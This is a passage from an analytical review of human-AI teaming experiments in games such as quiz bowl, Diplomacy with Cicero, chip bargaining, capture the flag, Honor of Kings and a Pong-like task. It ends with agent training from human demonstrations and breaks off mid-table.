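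People could adopt the agents' answers on the bonus questions. They first agreed on an answer without help, which the moderator recorded but did not score. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and gave a final answer, which was scored. Because this compares the same people on the same question, differences in skill or difficulty cannot explain a change between the two answers.

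### When teams muted their agents

Agents were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and people on 20.0%, so a team could gain by muting a poor agent. The researchers estimated what each team would have scored with its agents always active and with perfectly timed muting. Eight of the nine teams scored higher than they would have without muting, and these teams captured 79% of the gain available from perfect timing. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and missed points that its agents would have won.

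Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average. The researchers also report that mutings across all cases came 3.4 questions too early on average, which can't be right. Even if all the other mutings had been perfectly timed, the average would be only 1.8 questions early, and the late mutings make it later still.

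The 79% is an estimate, because nobody can know whether a person would have correctly answered a question that an agent spoiled with a wrong answer. The estimates also leave out the bonus questions, worth up to 30 points, which an agent can win for its team by answering first or lose by answering wrongly. The muting results show that people can limit the damage an agent does, but they don't show whether the team did better than the agent would have alone, because no agent played a match by itself.

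### How teams used advice

The bonus questions give a fuller comparison:

| Who answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, before seeing any advice | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two agents was right, if either was | 77.6% |
| Anyone at all, person or agent | 81.2% |
| Team, after seeing the advice | 81.7% |

The 77.6% baseline is hard to beat because nobody can know in advance which agent will be right on a given question. Neither of a team's agents could score above it alone, so on average the teams beat both of their own agents.

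By the researchers' measures, teams rarely misused advice. When people's first answer was wrong and an agent had the right one, they kept their own answer 3.9% of the time (39 of 998 cases). When their first answer was right, they gave it up for a wrong one 1.7% of the time (11 of 666). The conference version of *AI, Take the Wheel* gives slightly lower rates, 3.7% and 1.5%. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a University of Maryland magazine article, reports the researchers' conclusion that people believe in themselves less than they should. The counts above suggest the opposite, since teams wrongly trusted themselves more often than they wrongly trusted an agent.

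Both rates make the teams look better than they were. The paper does not count it as under-reliance when a team drops its own wrong answer for one agent's wrong answer, even if the other agent was right. When people did not know the answer and had to work out which agent to believe, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time, so they missed a correct answer about one time in six. The over-reliance rate is lowered by 421 cases in which the two agents agreed and no team was led astray. Where the agents disagreed, under-reliance was 6.2% and over-reliance 4.5%.

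Under-reliance was much higher, at 64.5%, when one agent backed the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. There were only 31 such cases, and the team kept its answer in 20 of them. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 79%, and the conference version of the paper gives the rate as 60.7%. Teams that were confident at the start kept their wrong answer in 17 of 21 cases, and unsure teams did so in 3 of 10.

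The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, but keeping their answer may have been sensible for these teams. A team in this position knows only that one agent agrees with it and the other does not. The researchers' breakdown implies at least 183 other cases in which the agents split this way and the team was right, so always switching would have corrected 31 answers and made at least 183 wrong. To do better, teams would have needed some way to tell when they were wrong.

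The agents' confidence scores were little help with this. When teams revised an answer and could not follow two agreeing agents, they relied on their own knowledge in 75.2% of cases and were right 90.9% of the time. They relied on confidence scores in only 11 cases and were right in six, too few to judge the scores by. People also tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks, a weak sign that an answer was correct. A better sign was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by GPT-4o. QANTA also describes teams that had discussed the right answer, Luxembourg City, but moved away from it after agents suggested Bonn and Brussels.

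Errors on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, which suggests teams learned to use their agents better. But each round had its own theme, such as music or spatial reasoning, so easier topics could explain some of the improvement.

### Whether the trivia teams showed synergy

The teams beat people alone by 39 percentage points and also beat their agents alone, so the tournaments are among the better evidence from real players that teams can outperform either. Several features of the tournaments' design probably made the gain look larger than it was.

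The comparison between teams and agents leaves out the best agent. At least one agent reached about 80% on the tournament questions, less than 2 points below the teams. With 1,440 bonus answers, chance alone could move the teams' score by 2 points in either direction. The teams may therefore have done no better on average than the strongest agent would have alone.

The score for people alone is probably too low. Their first answer earned no points, so they had little reason to work hard on it when advice was about to follow. They also got a second look at every question, and no control group had the same extra time without advice. A second discussion can help by itself, because a member who knew the answer may have failed to persuade the others the first time. The researchers note that they counted a team as wrong when that happened.

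The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, that teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the people nor the agents had it at first. Taken literally, this means 5.5% of the 19% of question parts that everyone initially got wrong, or about 15 answers. If it means 5.5% of all parts, it is about 79. The other results suggest a number in between. At the start, someone had the right answer on 81.2% of parts. Teams lost about 3 points' worth of these answers but finished half a point above 81.2%, so they must have found roughly 50 new ones. Some may have come from an agent's explanation that mentioned the right answer without choosing it, and others from people thinking again without the agents' help. Organisers could test this by giving some randomly chosen teams the extra time but no advice.

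To make teamwork useful, the question writers also wrote bonus questions that neither people nor agents could easily answer alone and that drew on the strengths of both. Even so, agents were ahead by more than 20 points on 45% of the questions, while people were ahead by that much on only 11%. Teams would probably have less to gain on questions written for an ordinary tournament.

Better models reduce the possible gain further. In 2019, four *Jeopardy!* champions beat the University of Maryland's quiz program by 190 to 160, according to Carroll. Five years later, GPT-4o won all four of its games against human teams at one site, according to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*. The 2025 agents used models of about that generation. Today's models are much stronger, so the 2025 result may not hold for current agents.

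The organisers' next tournament could settle some of this. QANTA's *Human Teams* describes a 2026 format in which human-agent pairs, people alone and agents alone all compete with one another. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* gives the dates as June 27 and 28, and adds that clues may include photographs, maps and diagrams, which might give people back some of their advantage. The comparison would be fair only if the same agents played both alone and in pairs, and if people did not choose whether to have a partner.

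### Cicero as an adviser in Diplomacy

The value of a move in Diplomacy depends on what the other six players do, whereas a trivia answer is right or wrong regardless of the opponents. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for territories called supply centres, and a player who holds more than half of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. They usually need one another's support to advance, but their agreements aren't binding.

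In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. It first chooses its moves, then writes messages to fit them. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and people, and Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players. Cicero chose strong moves, but it was less persuasive than human players, and people could reliably identify it. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, allowing some copies to discuss their moves added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

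Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. They ran 12 games with 41 human players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, they randomly assigned each player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Pholus updated its advice whenever the player sent a message.

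| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates understate how much the advice mattered. Pholus often made several suggestions in one turn, but a player could use at most one complete set of moves. Players also reworded messages before sending them, and novices' initial plans for a turn already matched an average of 80% of the suggested moves.

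Gu and colleagues used a regression to relate each turn's gain or loss of supply centres to the kind of advice, the player's experience, the power they controlled and the stage of the game. Players did best with advice on both moves and messages, and slightly better than average with advice on moves alone. Playing without advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 supply centres per turn, or roughly one over a 20-turn game. Advice on messages alone was associated with worse results, which fits Cicero's weakness as a negotiator. Players who follow a suggested message without knowing the plan behind it may also say one thing and do another.

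The researchers conclude that advice lets novices compete with experienced players. Novices received both kinds of advice in five games. One novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with. This is encouraging, but five games is a very small sample, and no group of novices played whole games without advice. The turn-by-turn comparison is more convincing because it used random assignment. It may underestimate the benefit, though, because a plan suggested on one turn can help on the next, when the player has no advice.

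The experiment had no condition in which Cicero took a player's seat and faced the same opponents, so it measured augmentation, not synergy. Cicero also competed in these games and won eight of the 12. If it filled every seat that people did not, it held about half the seats (43 of 84) and won two-thirds of the games. Twelve games are too few to establish that it was stronger than the advised players, but Wongkamjan and colleagues' results make this likely. Neither study suggests that a person with Cicero's advice would do better than Cicero alone.

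Experienced players may have done worse because they were reluctant to take advice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, on Diplodocus, a related agent for a version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus did well with risky strategies that people learn to avoid as they gain experience. Zijlstra suspected that experts could improve their average results by copying it, but added, "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game". However, players told Gu and colleagues that the advice they received could be short-sighted in complex positions and sometimes clashed with their alliances, so experienced players may have been right to reject it in those cases.

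An agent could also advise players on whom to believe. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using the part of Cicero that estimates how good an outcome is. A trusting novice might benefit more from such a warning than from a draft message, since Cicero is better at judging moves than at persuading people.

### When every player has an adviser

An adviser that raises one player's chance of winning may not raise anyone's once all the players have it. Suppose seven equally good players each have a weight of 1, and a player's chance of winning is their weight divided by the total, so each wins 1 in 7 games, or about 14%. If an adviser doubles a player's weight and only one player has it, that player wins 2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25% of games. If all seven have it, they all play better, but each still wins 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%.

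The benefit would disappear completely only if everyone gained equally. Novices accepted far more of Pholus's moves than experienced players did, so giving everyone an adviser might narrow the gap between them. Similarly, ordinary chess skill had little effect on results in centaur chess once all players had engines. Players with the same adviser might also use it to predict one another's moves, which could make its advice worse than when only one player had it.

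Gu and colleagues' estimates fall between these two situations. If the four advice settings were equally likely, each human rival had some form of advice on about three-quarters of turns. A player without advice was therefore usually at a disadvantage, and part of the 0.05 loss may reflect the rivals' gains from advice. An experimenter could measure how much by comparing games in which nobody, one player or everyone has an adviser.

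### Bargaining with AI help

In bargaining, by contrast, a good trade can leave both sides better off, so advice given to everyone can raise everyone's score. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two decided whether to accept. A group's score was its total gain divided by the largest gain that trading could have produced.

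Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. The adviser suggested an action that the player could change, the coach commented on the player's own plan, and the delegate acted without approval. Everyone in a group had access to the same kind of help and could decline it on any turn. The table also includes groups of people without AI, from an earlier experiment, and simulated groups of agents. Each of the last three scores is the score for people without AI plus the estimated effect of one kind of help.

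| Who played | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.537 |
| Agents only | 0.595 |
| People with an adviser | 0.543 |
| People with a coach | 0.563 |
| People with a delegate | 0.621 |

This is one of the few negotiation experiments with all three results needed to test for synergy, and it found none. Groups with an adviser or a coach scored below the agents. Groups with a delegate scored 0.026 above them, but the standard error of the delegate's effect was 0.040, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The delegate's gain over people without AI was also not statistically significant after correcting for tests of three kinds of help (p = 0.10). That comparison relies on the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups, which may have differed in other ways.

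Zhu and colleagues think people weakened the advice by filtering it. Players asked the adviser for help with 54.9% of their offers and changed 29.4% of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players with a coach kept their first decision 96% of the time.

Filtering does not fully explain why the delegate did better than the adviser. Accepted trades proposed with the adviser's help created almost as much value as those proposed by the delegate (3.20 and 3.29 per trade), and there were about as many of them (158 and 160). The gap was larger for trades that people proposed without help, which created 2.68 per trade in games with an adviser and 3.11 in games with a delegate. The delegate's offers may have encouraged everyone to make better offers. Zhu and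 colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that good bargainers preferred to play for themselves when the alternative was to hand over control.

The time limit may also have favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the agent took more than 10 seconds to respond. People with an adviser or a coach had to read and judge the response in the time that remained, while the delegate acted directly. Advice might therefore work better in a slower game.

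Players who had a delegate but never used it for an offer gained slightly more on average (0.218 of the possible group gain) than those who did (0.201), and both gained more than people in the earlier experiment (0.179). These differences are also uncertain, but they suggest that a player may benefit from a rival's agent in bargaining without using one. When Zhu and colleagues asked which kind of help people would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser, which had added almost nothing to the groups' scores, and 19% chose the delegate.

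## People and agents as separate players on one team

When a person and an agent control separate characters on the same side, each acts without the other's approval. Both have to play well individually and adapt to the other. A mixed team can win through strong individual play or good teamwork, so an evaluator needs a way to tell the two apart.

### Replacing one player at a time

One way to compare mixed teams with all-agent and all-human teams is to start with a team of agents and replace them with people one by one until only people are left. Every team plays the same opponents, so the change in results at each step shows the effect of replacing one more agent with a person.

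Suppose five agents win 80% of their games and five people win 20%. The odds of winning (wins divided by losses) are 4 for the agents and ¼ for the people. If a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, replacing an agent with a person always divides the odds by the same factor. Five replacements divide the odds by 16, so each divides them by the fifth root of 16, or about 1.74. The table compares the predicted win rates with an invented set of results.

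| Team | Predicted from strength alone | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 80% | 80% |
| 4 agents, 1 person | 70% | 66% |
| 3 agents, 2 people | 57% | 45% |
| 2 agents, 3 people | 43% | 35% |
| 1 agent, 4 people | 30% | 27% |
| 5 people | 20% | 20% |

The team of three agents and two people wins 25 percentage points more often than five people do. But based on its players' strength alone, it should have won 57% of its games, 12 points more than it did, and poor teamwork may explain the shortfall. An experimenter who tested only those two teams could miss this and conclude that people and agents work well together. If the mixed team had won 65%, its teamwork would have been better than expected, but five agents would still have been the better choice. To show synergy, it would have to win more than the 80% that five agents win.

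The prediction is only a rough guide, because players' strengths don't simply add up in every game. If opponents can single out the weakest player, for example, the first person to join may hurt the team's performance more than the fifth. A better control is to replace the person with a weaker agent that matches the person's individual skill. If the team does better with that agent, individual strength can't explain the difference.

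Results may also depend on which role the person takes. A team with five different roles has 2⁵ = 32 possible line-ups of people and agents. Testing each with the 1,565 games needed to detect a five-point difference would take about 50,000 games. Most experimenters can therefore test only a few line-ups, but these should include an all-agent team, an all-human team and a mixed team.

### Capture the flag

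*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test of mixed teams. DeepMind trained 30 agents together to play two-against-two capture the flag on randomly generated maps in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the flag from the other team's base and bring it home, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games with changing teammates from the group, but never with a person.

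The researchers then recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and randomly paired them with other people or with agents. The players could not communicate and did not know which kind of teammate they had. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. Pairs of people never beat a pair of agents, while mixed pairs did so about 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, including people.

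Individual strength could produce the same result. A pair of agents should win half its games against an equally good pair. Replacing one agent with a person reduced the win rate to 5%, which divides the odds of winning by 19, from 1:1 to 1:19. If replacing the other agent divides the odds by 19 again, two people should win about 0.3% of their games. They would then probably win none in a small tournament, even if the agents in mixed pairs did nothing to cooperate with their human partners. The mixed pairs did much worse than the agents alone, so there was no synergy.

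Individual agents were more accurate and faster than people. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base, and the agents' tags were 80% accurate, compared with 48% for people. The agents also responded to a newly visible opponent in about 0.26 seconds, less than half the time people took. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents still won more often than people, so better aim explains only part of their lead.

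Jaderberg and colleagues' ratings don't measure how much teamwork contributed, because the researchers calculated them by assuming that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, as in the prediction above. A player who works well with people but badly with agents therefore gets a single rating.

The results for human pairs might also have been better with practice and communication. In a separate test, two professional game testers who could talk played repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single map, they could win consistently. They had studied the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps and coordinated their flag captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of their games and drew 6.3%. The testers played only with each other, so a useful comparison would pair one tester with an agent, with the same amount of practice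 and some way to communicate.

### Why a strong opponent may be a poor teammate

OpenAI also had people play Dota 2 alongside copies of OpenAI Five, the system it had trained through self-play. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) notes that mixed teams did well in both Dota 2 and capture the flag, but warns that this may reflect the agents' individual ability. OpenAI Five could already compete with human experts, so a team with several copies of it might win even if the copies ignored their human teammates. To measure the people's contribution, OpenAI would have needed to test a team of five copies and a team of five people against the same opponents as the mixed team.

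Carroll and colleagues explain why an agent that succeeds against people may not succeed as their teammate. Suppose an agent expects its opponent to play perfectly and chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent may get 7. Now suppose the agent expects a partner to play perfectly and chooses a move that would earn the team 8 points. If the partner makes a mistake, the team may get only 1, and a safer move would have been better. An agent that overestimates people therefore does better than it expects when they are opponents, but worse when they are teammates.

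In a team-against-team game, self-play may teach an agent to attack well, which is useful with any teammate, but it may also teach the agent to rely on a teammate arriving at exactly the right moment. Carroll and colleagues found that in the cooperative kitchen game Overcooked, agents trained by self-play did much worse with people than with copies of themselves.

### Communication in Honor of Kings

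Honor of Kings is a video game in which two teams of five compete on a symmetrical map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the crystal in the enemy's base. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) lists timely support, shared resources and protection as ways agents can help human teammates. Players also need to agree on plans, such as when to attack a dragon together. They can do this by placing signals on a small map that their teammates can see.

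Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, taught agents to send and respond to these signals. They turned each signal into a command with a place, an action and a time limit of 20 seconds, within which people complete about 80% of such plans. The researchers trained the system in three stages:

- One neural network learned from the games of top players which commands people tend to give.
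- A second learned through self-play to carry out commands without winning less often.
- A third learned to choose the most valuable command from those the team had sent.

In tests without people, the resulting agents won 57.8% of 600 games against WuKong, then the strongest Honor of Kings system. Agents that ignored commands won 49.2%, and those that followed randomly chosen commands won 18.5%. Following teammates' commands therefore helped only when the agents could tell good commands from bad ones.

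Gao and colleagues then recruited 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. The players did not know which type of agent they had as teammates. The opponents were always five agents that ignored commands.

| Type of agent on the team | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores commands | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Follows a random command | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
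| Chooses the best command | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Agents that chose the best command raised the team's win rate by 10 to 14 percentage points compared with agents that ignored commands. This is fairly good evidence that communication helped, because the same people faced the same opponents with both types of agent. The comparison doesn't show which direction of communication mattered more, since the better agents both sent commands and responded to them. People followed 73% to 79% of the better agents' commands, but only 36% to 41% of commands from agents that chose them at random.

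The experiment did not include all-agent or all-human teams under the same conditions. By symmetry, though, five agents that ignore commands should win half their games against five identical agents. Replacing one agent with a top-1% player therefore lowered the team's win rate by about 8 percentage points, and replacing one with a top-30% player lowered it by 27.

Each additional top human player also lowered the team's odds of winning by more than the last. The odds fell by 28% with the first person, about half with the second and three-quarters with the third. Perhaps people and agents increasingly pursued different plans, or perhaps the team needed a minimum number of strong players to compete. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the people with agents weakened to the same level.

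The 54% win rate is above the 50% expected from five agents that ignore commands, but a fairer test of synergy is to compare it with the win rate of five agents that choose the best command, which was about 58% against WuKong. Even this comparison is inexact, because those agents could communicate with one another, whereas the agents in the human experiment could communicate only with people. Gao and colleagues had also slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to human ability.

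Chance could also account for the difference. If each of the 15 top players played 20 games with each type of agent, the 95% interval around 54% runs from about 48% to 60%, before allowing for repeated games by the same people. The experiment shows that better communication reduced how much adding a person hurt the team's performance, but not whether any mixed team was better than a team of the best agents.

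Players also rated their teammates from 1 to 5. Top players gave an average overall rating of 4.5 to agents that chose the best command, 2.5 to those that ignored commands and 1.2 to those that followed random commands. Yet they judged the agents that followed random commands slightly more responsive than those that ignored commands. Players seem to have preferred an unresponsive teammate that played well to a more responsive one that hurt their chances of winning.

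### Teams that never trained together

The MARL-BattleGrounds study tests teamwork in more detail. Its game gives five characters different roles. For example, the Priest heals but cannot attack, while the Mage does a lot of damage but is easily killed. Every character has a powerful special ability that takes 30 turns to recharge. A team scores by killing opponents and needs 20 points to win. All characters act at the same time each turn, and a separate copy of the learned policy controls each one.

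Hawili and colleagues ran a tournament between six trained teams and three sets of hand-written rules. An expert human controlling all five characters then played three games against the winning team and won 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. In 960 games on the same maps, no other program had beaten the winning team by more than 14 points.

The expert was much better than the learned team at combining special abilities. The expert used 89% of them within four turns of a teammate's, while the learned team used 57%, no better than the roughly 60% expected by chance. The learned team's Mage used its temporary damage boost 16 times, never with an enemy within reach, while the expert's Mage had an enemy within reach 14 times out of 15.

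These results show that much better coordination was possible than the agents had learned, but not how well five people would have done, because the comparison did not include such a team. The expert controlled every character and could plan a joint attack alone, while five people would have to agree on it. The expert also had unlimited time to think before each turn.

In three further games, the expert played the Mage beside four agents from the winning team, against the tournament's second-placed team, and won two. The score margins in all three games were within the range of the all-agent team's results against the same opponent, on the same maps and from the same starting ends, so the mixed team was not clearly better or worse than the agents alone. These games can't be compared directly with the expert's first three wins, which were against a different opponent.

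The expert rated trust, fluency and the agents' predictability at 1 out of 7, but rated their own share of the work at 7. The expert also reported adapting to the agents (5) but said the agents did not adapt in return (1). All these human results come from six games played by the game's designer, so they can't show how ordinary players would do.

Hawili and colleagues had far more data on how agents work with unfamiliar agents. They took the winning team and replaced one character at a time with the same character from one of the other five trained teams. This gave 25 mixed teams, and each played 1,800 games against the same opponents as the original. In 24 of the 25, the unfamiliar agent lowered the team's average margin, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. Replacing a character with one that acted at random lowered the margin by about 10 points on average, so most of the unfamiliar agents were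 still useful players.

Individual strength does not explain these losses well. The average loss was about 4 points with agents from the second-placed team, but only about 1 with agents from the third-placed team. The third-placed team used the same type of neural network, inputs and rewards as the winner, so its agents may have played similarly.

The newcomers' positions were a clearer explanation. Among newcomers in the same role, those who stood farther from their teammates generally hurt the team's performance more. Distance matters in this game because healing and some protective effects reach only nearby characters. The second-placed team's agents stayed closest together on their own team, but strayed when they joined the winning team. The winning team's four remaining agents barely adjusted, and their Priest healed most newcomers less effectively than it had healed the agents they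 replaced.

A person would also be an unfamiliar teammate, and the expert's ratings fit this pattern of agents that don't adapt. But people can notice that the Priest has fallen behind and move closer, which none of the newcomers had learned to do with this team. Human teammates might therefore hurt the team's performance less than equally skilled agents would. Researchers could test this directly in Hawili and colleagues' game by having people of different abilities play each role in turn against the same opponents.

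### When the partner is no better than a person

Strong agents can hide poor teamwork, so researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia used a machine partner with roughly human skill. They report the experiment in two papers. *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* (Bennett, Hedley and colleagues, 2023) focuses on performance, while *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams* (Hedley, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) examines how the players moved. In the game, which resembled Pong, two players each moved a paddle left and right to hit balls and could not talk to each other. After exclusions, the data covered 63 pairs of people and 288 people who played with a machine.

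Each pair played in three ways. In the separate condition, half the balls belonged to each player. In the other two, either player could hit any ball, and the instructions were either to maximise a shared score or to outscore the other player. The researchers calculated each team's gain or loss as

C = p(A) × p(B) − p(AB),

where p(A) and p(B) are the shares of balls each player missed in the separate condition, and p(AB) is the share the pair missed when either could hit any ball. If the players act independently, a ball gets through only when both miss it. For example, players who miss 40% and 30% alone should together miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. If they actually miss 20%, C is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, which suggests that playing together cost them 8 percentage points.

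Human pairs and human-machine pairs both had negative scores on average, but the human pairs did better. The University of Newcastle's *The best team player* reports that the researchers matched the machine's skill to the human players', so a weak machine is unlikely to explain the difference. People also kept their paddles farther apart when cooperating than when competing, by 12% of the screen's width with a human partner but only 3% with a machine. The human pairs seem to have divided the screen between them, which would stop both players from chasing the same ball.

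The negative scores are weaker evidence that teamwork did harm, because the formula sets a demanding standard. Suppose two players with three balls each both miss 40% in the separate condition. When they share all six balls, the formula assumes that each can still reach 60% of them, which would require each player to hit twice as many as before. If they hit the same total as they did separately, they still miss 40%, but the formula predicts 16%, so the score shows a loss of 24 points. Some of the measured loss may therefore occur because a player can't be in two places at once.

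The comparison between human pairs and human-machine pairs is more useful, although the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and people with machine partners were on average seven years older. The formula adjusts for some differences in skill by using each person's results from the separate condition, but people who play equally well alone might still differ in how well they work with a partner. The experiment also had no pairs of machines, so it cannot test for synergy.

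### When people only think their teammate is an agent

People may also play differently simply because they believe a teammate is a machine. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, studied this by telling participants that a human expert was an AI agent called Alice. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One player controlled left-right direction, one up-down direction and one thrust, and each had only a partial view. Ten teams had three ordinary participants. In the other 12, the expert posed as Alice and controlled the thrust.

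The all-human teams passed through significantly more rings. By the standard formula, this was a very large difference of about two standard deviations. The teams did about equally well with wide rings, but the all-human teams did better with narrower ones. They were also clearly ahead in the second and third sessions but not in the first. Participants trusted "Alice" more as the sessions went on, but their teams still performed worse.

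Participants who thought they had an AI teammate spoke less and moved their controls more often, although the thrust player acted about as often in both kinds of team. Qin and colleagues suggest that the participants were trying to compensate for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings, and that the extra movements disrupted the team. That fits the data, but the participants could also have been correcting a spacecraft that was already off course.

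The experiment can't show that the label alone caused the difference. In the all-human teams, the thrust player was new to the task and could learn alongside the others. The expert already knew the task and had been trained to behave consistently from trial to trial, so they may have adapted less to their teammates. The researchers also tested the two kinds of team in separate phases with different participants. A cleaner experiment would give every team the same expert and randomly assign whether the expert was introduced as a person or an AI.

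The spacecraft task had no opponents, but the same problem can affect tests in competitive games. Replacing a human player with an agent may change both the teammate's behaviour and what the other players believe about it. Hiding the players' identities reduced this problem in the capture-the-flag tournament. Experimenters could also measure the effect of these beliefs directly by using both human and agent teammates and telling players, at random, that each was a person or an AI. This deception would need ethical approval, and the agent would have to play convincingly enough to pass as human.

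## Training agents on human demonstrations and corrections

People can also help before a match by teaching an agent that then plays without them. Demonstrations, feedback and corrections require different work from the person and give the agent different information.

### Three ways to teach an agent

Demonstrations show the agent a person's complete games, including good moves that the agent might need thousands of games to find by trial and error. But the person has to play every moment, even the easy ones, and a competent player rarely gets into the kind of trouble that a learner does. If an agent copies a demonstrator correctly at 99% of steps, it gets through 300 steps without a mistake in only about 5% of games (0.99³⁰⁰). After its first mistake, it may face a situation that no demonstration covers.

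With evaluative feedback, a person watches the agent and marks its actions right or wrong. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on an algorithm called Advise, which counts the marks for each action in each situation. Suppose a trainer's marks are correct with probability C, and an action has Δ more "right" marks than "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now

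C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C, the probability that a person's mark is correct, is 0.8, one "right" mark gives an action an 80% probability of being optimal, and two give it about 94%. Advise uses these probabilities to change the agent's policy directly, not its reward. Marking takes less skill than demonstrating, because people can often recognise a bad move without being able to find a good one. A mark also gives less information than a demonstration, since "wrong" rules out only one of the available actions.

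In policy correction, a person takes over only when a trained agent makes a mistake, and the recorded takeover shows how to recover from a mistake the agent actually made. But the person must pay attention throughout and notice each mistake in time, and the method requires an agent already trained well enough to be worth correcting.

### How the airport drones learn

Islam and colleagues compared demonstrations with corrections in their airport game. In the harder version, five defending drones start near the restricted zone. The intruder starts about 1,000 metres away and flies to a random point before heading for the zone. A defender must come within 10 metres of the intruder to neutralise it, and the radar has a 5% chance of missing the intruder each second. The defenders are no faster than the intruder, so they have to predict its path and cut it off.

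The drones learn by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each available action. Here, it estimates one value for each of the two directions a drone can turn, and the drone normally takes the higher. During training it sometimes turns at random, to find out whether the other choice is better. After each step, the program compares its earlier estimate with a target:

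target = r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best-looking action there, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the network estimated 0.50, the drone received 0.02, and the best next action has an estimated value of 0.60. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.614, so the program adjusts the network to raise the estimate of 0.50. Islam and colleagues use one network to pick a′ and an older copy to estimate its value, because a network that does both tends to be too optimistic.

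The program repeats this on batches of 64 steps from past games. When demonstrations are available, 30% of each batch comes from them and 70% from the agent's own games.

### A loss that favours demonstrated actions

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Islam and colleagues took theirs from a method that Hester and colleagues had published in 2018 for a single agent:

J = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2.

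The λs set how much each of the last three terms counts.

- J_DQ is the squared gap between the estimate and the target, which is (0.614 − 0.50)² ≈ 0.013 in the example.
- J_n makes the same comparison with a target that adds up the real rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate. A win at the end of a demonstration therefore raises the value of earlier actions sooner.
- J_E favours the demonstrator's action, a_E. It equals the largest value of Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) over all actions a, minus Q(s, a_E). The margin l is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for any other.
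- J_L2 penalises large weights in the network, which discourages it from memorising a small set of demonstrations.

If the demonstrator turned left and the network values left at 0.5 and right at 0.4, the loss J_E is (0.4 + 0.8) − 0.5 = 0.7. The loss falls to zero only when the network values left at least 0.8 higher than right, so it pushes the agent to copy the demonstrator regardless of the rewards.

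The J_E term probably played no part in the results. *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, reports that J_E and J_L2 failed to improve learning and were left out. The later paper gives the full formula and the margin of 0.8, but its description of training names only the first two terms. Without J_E, the agent is not trained to copy human players. It learns from recorded human games the same way it learns from its own, by seeing which actions led to a win.

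### What the corrections achieved

In the harder scenario, people controlling all five drones won 64% of games, and a hand-written program won 53%. The agent trained without help reached about 80%. An agent trained with 500 corrected games passed 80% after 1,000 training games, whereas the unaided agent needed 5,000 or more. (Elsewhere in the paper, Islam and colleagues say that it reached 80% in 3,500.)

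Islam's 2024 thesis gives the final success rates, averaged over five training runs:

| Training data besides the agent's own games | Final success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
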